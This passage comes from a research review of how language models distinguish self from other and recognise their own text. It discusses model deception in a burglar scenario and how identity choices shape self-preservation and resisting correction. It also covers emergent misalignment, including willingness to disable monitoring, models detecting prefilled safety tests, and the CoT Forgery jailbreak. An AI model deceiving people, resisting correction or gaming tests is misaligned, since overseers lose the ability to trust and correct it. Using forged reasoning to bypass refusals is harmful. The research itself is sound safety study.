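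| The model recognises tests | authorship if the test uses prefills, otherwise often none |

Developers can change one boundary without deliberately changing the others. A role embedding marks a passage as coming from a tool, but it doesn't identify who wrote the passage or give the network a reason to value its own survival. St. Amand and colleagues moved the authorship boundary by training a model to claim another model's texts. A system prompt can describe a model as a character rather than a set of weights, which may change what the model tries to preserve, without changing any role tags.

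Sharpening one boundary could have side effects. Training models to recognise their own summaries, for example, has also made them prefer those summaries. A developer who sharpens one boundary therefore needs to test for changes in the others.

### Self-other overlap training

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried to weaken the boundary between self and other by training models to process themselves and others more similarly. They reasoned that deception depends on distinguishing self from other, so reducing the distinction should reduce deception. They took the idea from neuroscience, where some studies link empathy to overlap between the brain's responses to one's own experiences and to other people's.

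In their main test, the model is in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains a cheap object and another contains an expensive one, and both the model and Bob want to steal the expensive one. Bob asks the model where the expensive object is, and the researchers counted the answer as deceptive if the model directed him to the cheap one.

For training, they wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whom they referred to. One prompt said that "you" planned to steal an item and asked which room you would suggest to yourself. The other said that Bob planned to steal it and asked which room you would suggest to Bob. They ran the model on both and reduced the mean squared difference between the resulting activations,

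$$L = \frac{1}{n}\,\lVert A_{\text{self}} - A_{\text{other}} \rVert^2,$$

where $A_{\text{self}}$ and $A_{\text{other}}$ are the outputs of one attention layer for the two prompts and $n$ is the number of values compared. The loss never mentions honesty. It works indirectly, because a model advising itself has no reason to name the wrong room.

The table gives the share of deceptive answers. In the Treasure Hunt, a different story in which the model could mislead Bob, all three models deceived him about 100% of the time before training.

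| Model | Before training | When asked to be honest | After training | Treasure Hunt after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 0% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 0% |

The larger models thus became honest in a story they had not seen in training, while Mistral did not. The two larger models scored slightly lower on a general test of conversation, dropping from 8.81 to 8.40 and from 8.96 to 8.5 out of 10. Small agents trained by reinforcement learning also deceived less in a task where they could lure another agent to a false goal.

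In the burglar story and its seven variations, however, the honest answer was always the room with the expensive object, so a model could pass by learning to name that room without becoming more honest in general. The story is also an odd measure of safety, since many people would want an assistant to mislead a burglar.

The main objection is that a helpful model needs the distinction between self and other. If a user wants coffee, the model should get it for them, not act as if it wanted one itself. It must also be able to think the user is wrong. Carauleanu and colleagues tested part of this with a scenario in which the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, and the model had to report where Bob thought it was. Mistral and Gemma still answered correctly every time after training, and CalmeRys did so 95.2% of the time.

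This shows that the models could still report someone else's belief when asked, but not that they could hold on to their own under pressure. Greater overlap between self and other could plausibly make sycophancy worse. A test would have to give the trained models questions on which the user confidently states a wrong answer.

*Artificial Empathy* (2026), which draws inspiration from the method, criticises it as driven mainly by intuition and dependent on correctly locating the representations of self and other. This dependence is a serious problem because research on speaker representations has found that models use the same directions for the current speaker, whether that is the Assistant or the user. Changing how the network represents "you" in a burglar story may have little effect on how it represents the Assistant in an ordinary conversation.

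### Which entity a model identifies with

Self-protection also depends on what a model takes itself to be. *The Artificial Self* lists six candidates: the weights, a character, one conversation, the model together with its tools and memory, a lineage of successive models, and all the instances running at once.

A model that wanted to preserve itself would behave differently depending on what it identified with. If it identified with its weights, it might resist developers who tried to modify or delete them. If it identified with its character, it might accept new weights but try to get its conversations into the next model's training data. A model that identified with a lineage could regard its replacement as something like growing older. One that identified with a collective might sacrifice individual instances to benefit the rest.

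*The Artificial Self* reports that telling a model to adopt a different one of these identities can change its behavior as much as giving it different goals. If this holds widely, some apparent self-preservation in tests may depend on how the tests are worded. For example, a scenario that describes replacing the weights as death implies that the model is its weights.

The follow-up post *models differ in identity propensities* examined which identities models prefer. The researchers gave each model an identity in its system prompt, then asked it to rate possible replacements from −2 to +2. Across 15 models, identities based on the weights or on a character averaged about +0.6. A list of rules for behaviour averaged −0.96, and an identity containing contradictions averaged −1.72. A reworded version of the weights identity scored almost the same as the original, so wording alone doesn't explain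 the ratings.

A second experiment offered 13 models all six identities and had them rate each from 1 to 5. Models that began with only a name and the words "an AI assistant" rated the character highest in 11 of 13 cases. But once a model had been assigned any of the six identities, it usually preferred to keep it. Across the models, each assigned identity was the top choice in 75% to 96% of trials. GPT-5.2, however, never chose to remain a collective.

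Developers therefore seem to have considerable freedom to choose an identity that gives a model little reason to resist correction. But these results are ratings, and a model that prefers to be a character may not act on that preference. Training also teaches many models how to talk about themselves, which could explain some of the results. *incoherent ai identities can also be stable* found that a contradictory version of the character identity scored higher than the coherent collective one, so coherence doesn't guarantee a high rating.

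Identifying with a character also leaves open whether a model counts other systems with that character as itself. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) argues that two systems could have the same functional self and still be separate candidates for moral concern. Likewise, a model could recognise that a copy shares its character without treating the copy's interests as its own.

### Training models to recognise their own work

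The most direct recent evidence favours sharpening the authorship boundary, with some reservations. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, such as on insecure code, makes a model broadly harmful. They tested GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct. For self-recognition training, they taught each model to pass the pairwise choice test on 2,000 news articles, with Claude as the other writer.

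The misalignment score averaged four measures: false answers on a truthfulness test, harmful replies to open questions, willingness to disable monitoring, and willingness to frame a colleague to gain power. Training on unpopular artistic tastes raised GPT-4.1's score from 0.03 to 0.49. Further training on self-recognition, correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge each lowered it to between 0.05 and 0.08. In Qwen, self-recognition training lowered the score least of the four. Reversing the misalignment apparently doesn't require training that is specific to the self.

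Self-recognition training worked better as a precaution. In GPT-4.1, it was the only intervention that lowered all four measures when given before the harmful training. In Qwen, early training on correct financial or medical advice made later training on risky financial advice more damaging. Self-recognition training did not make the results substantially worse in any model, though training on correct medical advice protected Seed better against the risky financial advice.

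Harmful training also disrupted what models said about themselves. When Tagade and colleagues asked "Who are you?" 100 times, most of the misaligned models gave many different answers and often failed to name themselves or their developer. Their accuracy at recognising their own summaries generally fell to about chance.

To test whether this confusion contributes to misalignment, the researchers trained models on the same summaries with randomly chosen answers. Misalignment rose in Qwen and Seed, whether this training came before or after training on the harmful data. OpenAI's safety checks rejected all the GPT-4.1 versions, so the researchers could not measure them. The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment destabilises a model's character instead of giving it a coherent evil one.

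The results from training on random answers are weaker evidence than they appear. Most models were already near chance at recognition after the harmful training, so the random answers could have reduced it only a little, yet misalignment still rose. Learning to give arbitrary answers might itself increase misalignment. Training on random answers to a question unrelated to identity, such as the number of words in a summary, would help to separate this effect from that of lost recognition.

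A stable identity can have risks as well as benefits. Tagade and colleagues found that emergent misalignment fell substantially when they removed the system prompt that told a model who it was. They suggest that a well-defined character can become a target for harmful training, so developers should also train models to maintain it.

These results count against the fear that a model must become more self-protective if it recognises its own text. Early self-recognition training made GPT-4.1 less willing to disable monitoring or seek power after harmful training. But none of the four measures covers a model's favouritism towards its own work, which increased in the experiment by Panickssery and colleagues. An experiment that measured both effects after the same training would show whether developers can get the safety benefit without the favouritism.

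### Prefills in tests and training

Better recognition of authorship would also make some safety tests harder to interpret. Evaluators use prefills to put a model in situations that rarely arise naturally. In one kind of test, prefilled Assistant messages show the model doing something seriously harmful, and the evaluators check whether it continues. If it stops, they want to conclude that it would also stop wrongdoing it had started itself.

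That conclusion fails if the model stopped because it recognised the messages as someone else's, and developers could then overestimate how well aligned the model is. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues asked models after such tests whether they had written the earlier messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing 88% of the harmful transcripts. This figure probably overstates true recognition, because the model may deny any conduct that seems out of character. The researchers had no comparable harmful transcripts that Opus had written, so they could not measure how often it would falsely deny writing its own. A denial when asked also does not prove that the model considered authorship while deciding whether to continue.

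The same ability could weaken safeguards in which developers edit or replace the output of a model they do not trust, because a model that notices the change learns something about the safeguard. Wang and colleagues advise evaluators to make prefills more realistic and to measure separately whether models detect them and whether they resist them. Detection fell when another model was given a few samples of the target model's writing to imitate.

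A related problem can arise in training when a developer starts a model's reasoning with a good opening and trains the model on what follows. *From Simulation to Enaction* warns that this puts the model in an unfamiliar state, so it may not behave as it naturally would. What it learns might not carry over to reasoning it begins itself, though the study did not test this.

This creates a real trade-off. A model that detects prefills well is harder to jailbreak with them and also harder to test with them.

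### Distrust of a model's own reasoning

If developers try to protect a model without sharpening its sense of role, it may come to distrust itself. Developers might be tempted to do this because of attacks like CoT Forgery, in which Ye and colleagues added fake reasoning to harmful requests. Under standard attacks, the six models tested complied with at most 4% of such requests. With the fake reasoning, the three GPT-5 models complied with 17% to 52%, and the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini with more than 80%. Absurd arguments, such as that a request was acceptable because the user was wearing a green shirt, worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% versus 63% of the time).

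Training models to be suspicious of text that sounds like reasoning would work poorly as a defence if they relied on the same cues as the role probes. On those probes, the fake reasoning scored higher on average than the model's real reasoning, which reached only 68%, so a model using those cues could not reject most of the fakes without also rejecting much of its own thinking.

Ye and colleagues expect several drawbacks. Attackers could keep rewording their fakes until one passed, and the model would have to use part of its capacity to check its own thoughts. Its reasoning would also explain its actions less reliably, because the model would no longer always act on its conclusions. People who monitor the model by reading its reasoning would therefore learn less. Ye and colleagues did not train a model this way, so the size of these drawbacks is unknown.

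A model that distinguishes roles sharply could avoid the problem by distrusting reasoning only when it appears in a user message or tool result. This would not protect it from a prefill inside genuine reasoning tags, where the role is correct but someone else wrote the text. To detect the prefill, the model would have to recognise its own chain of thought, which the open models tested so far do only slightly better than chance.
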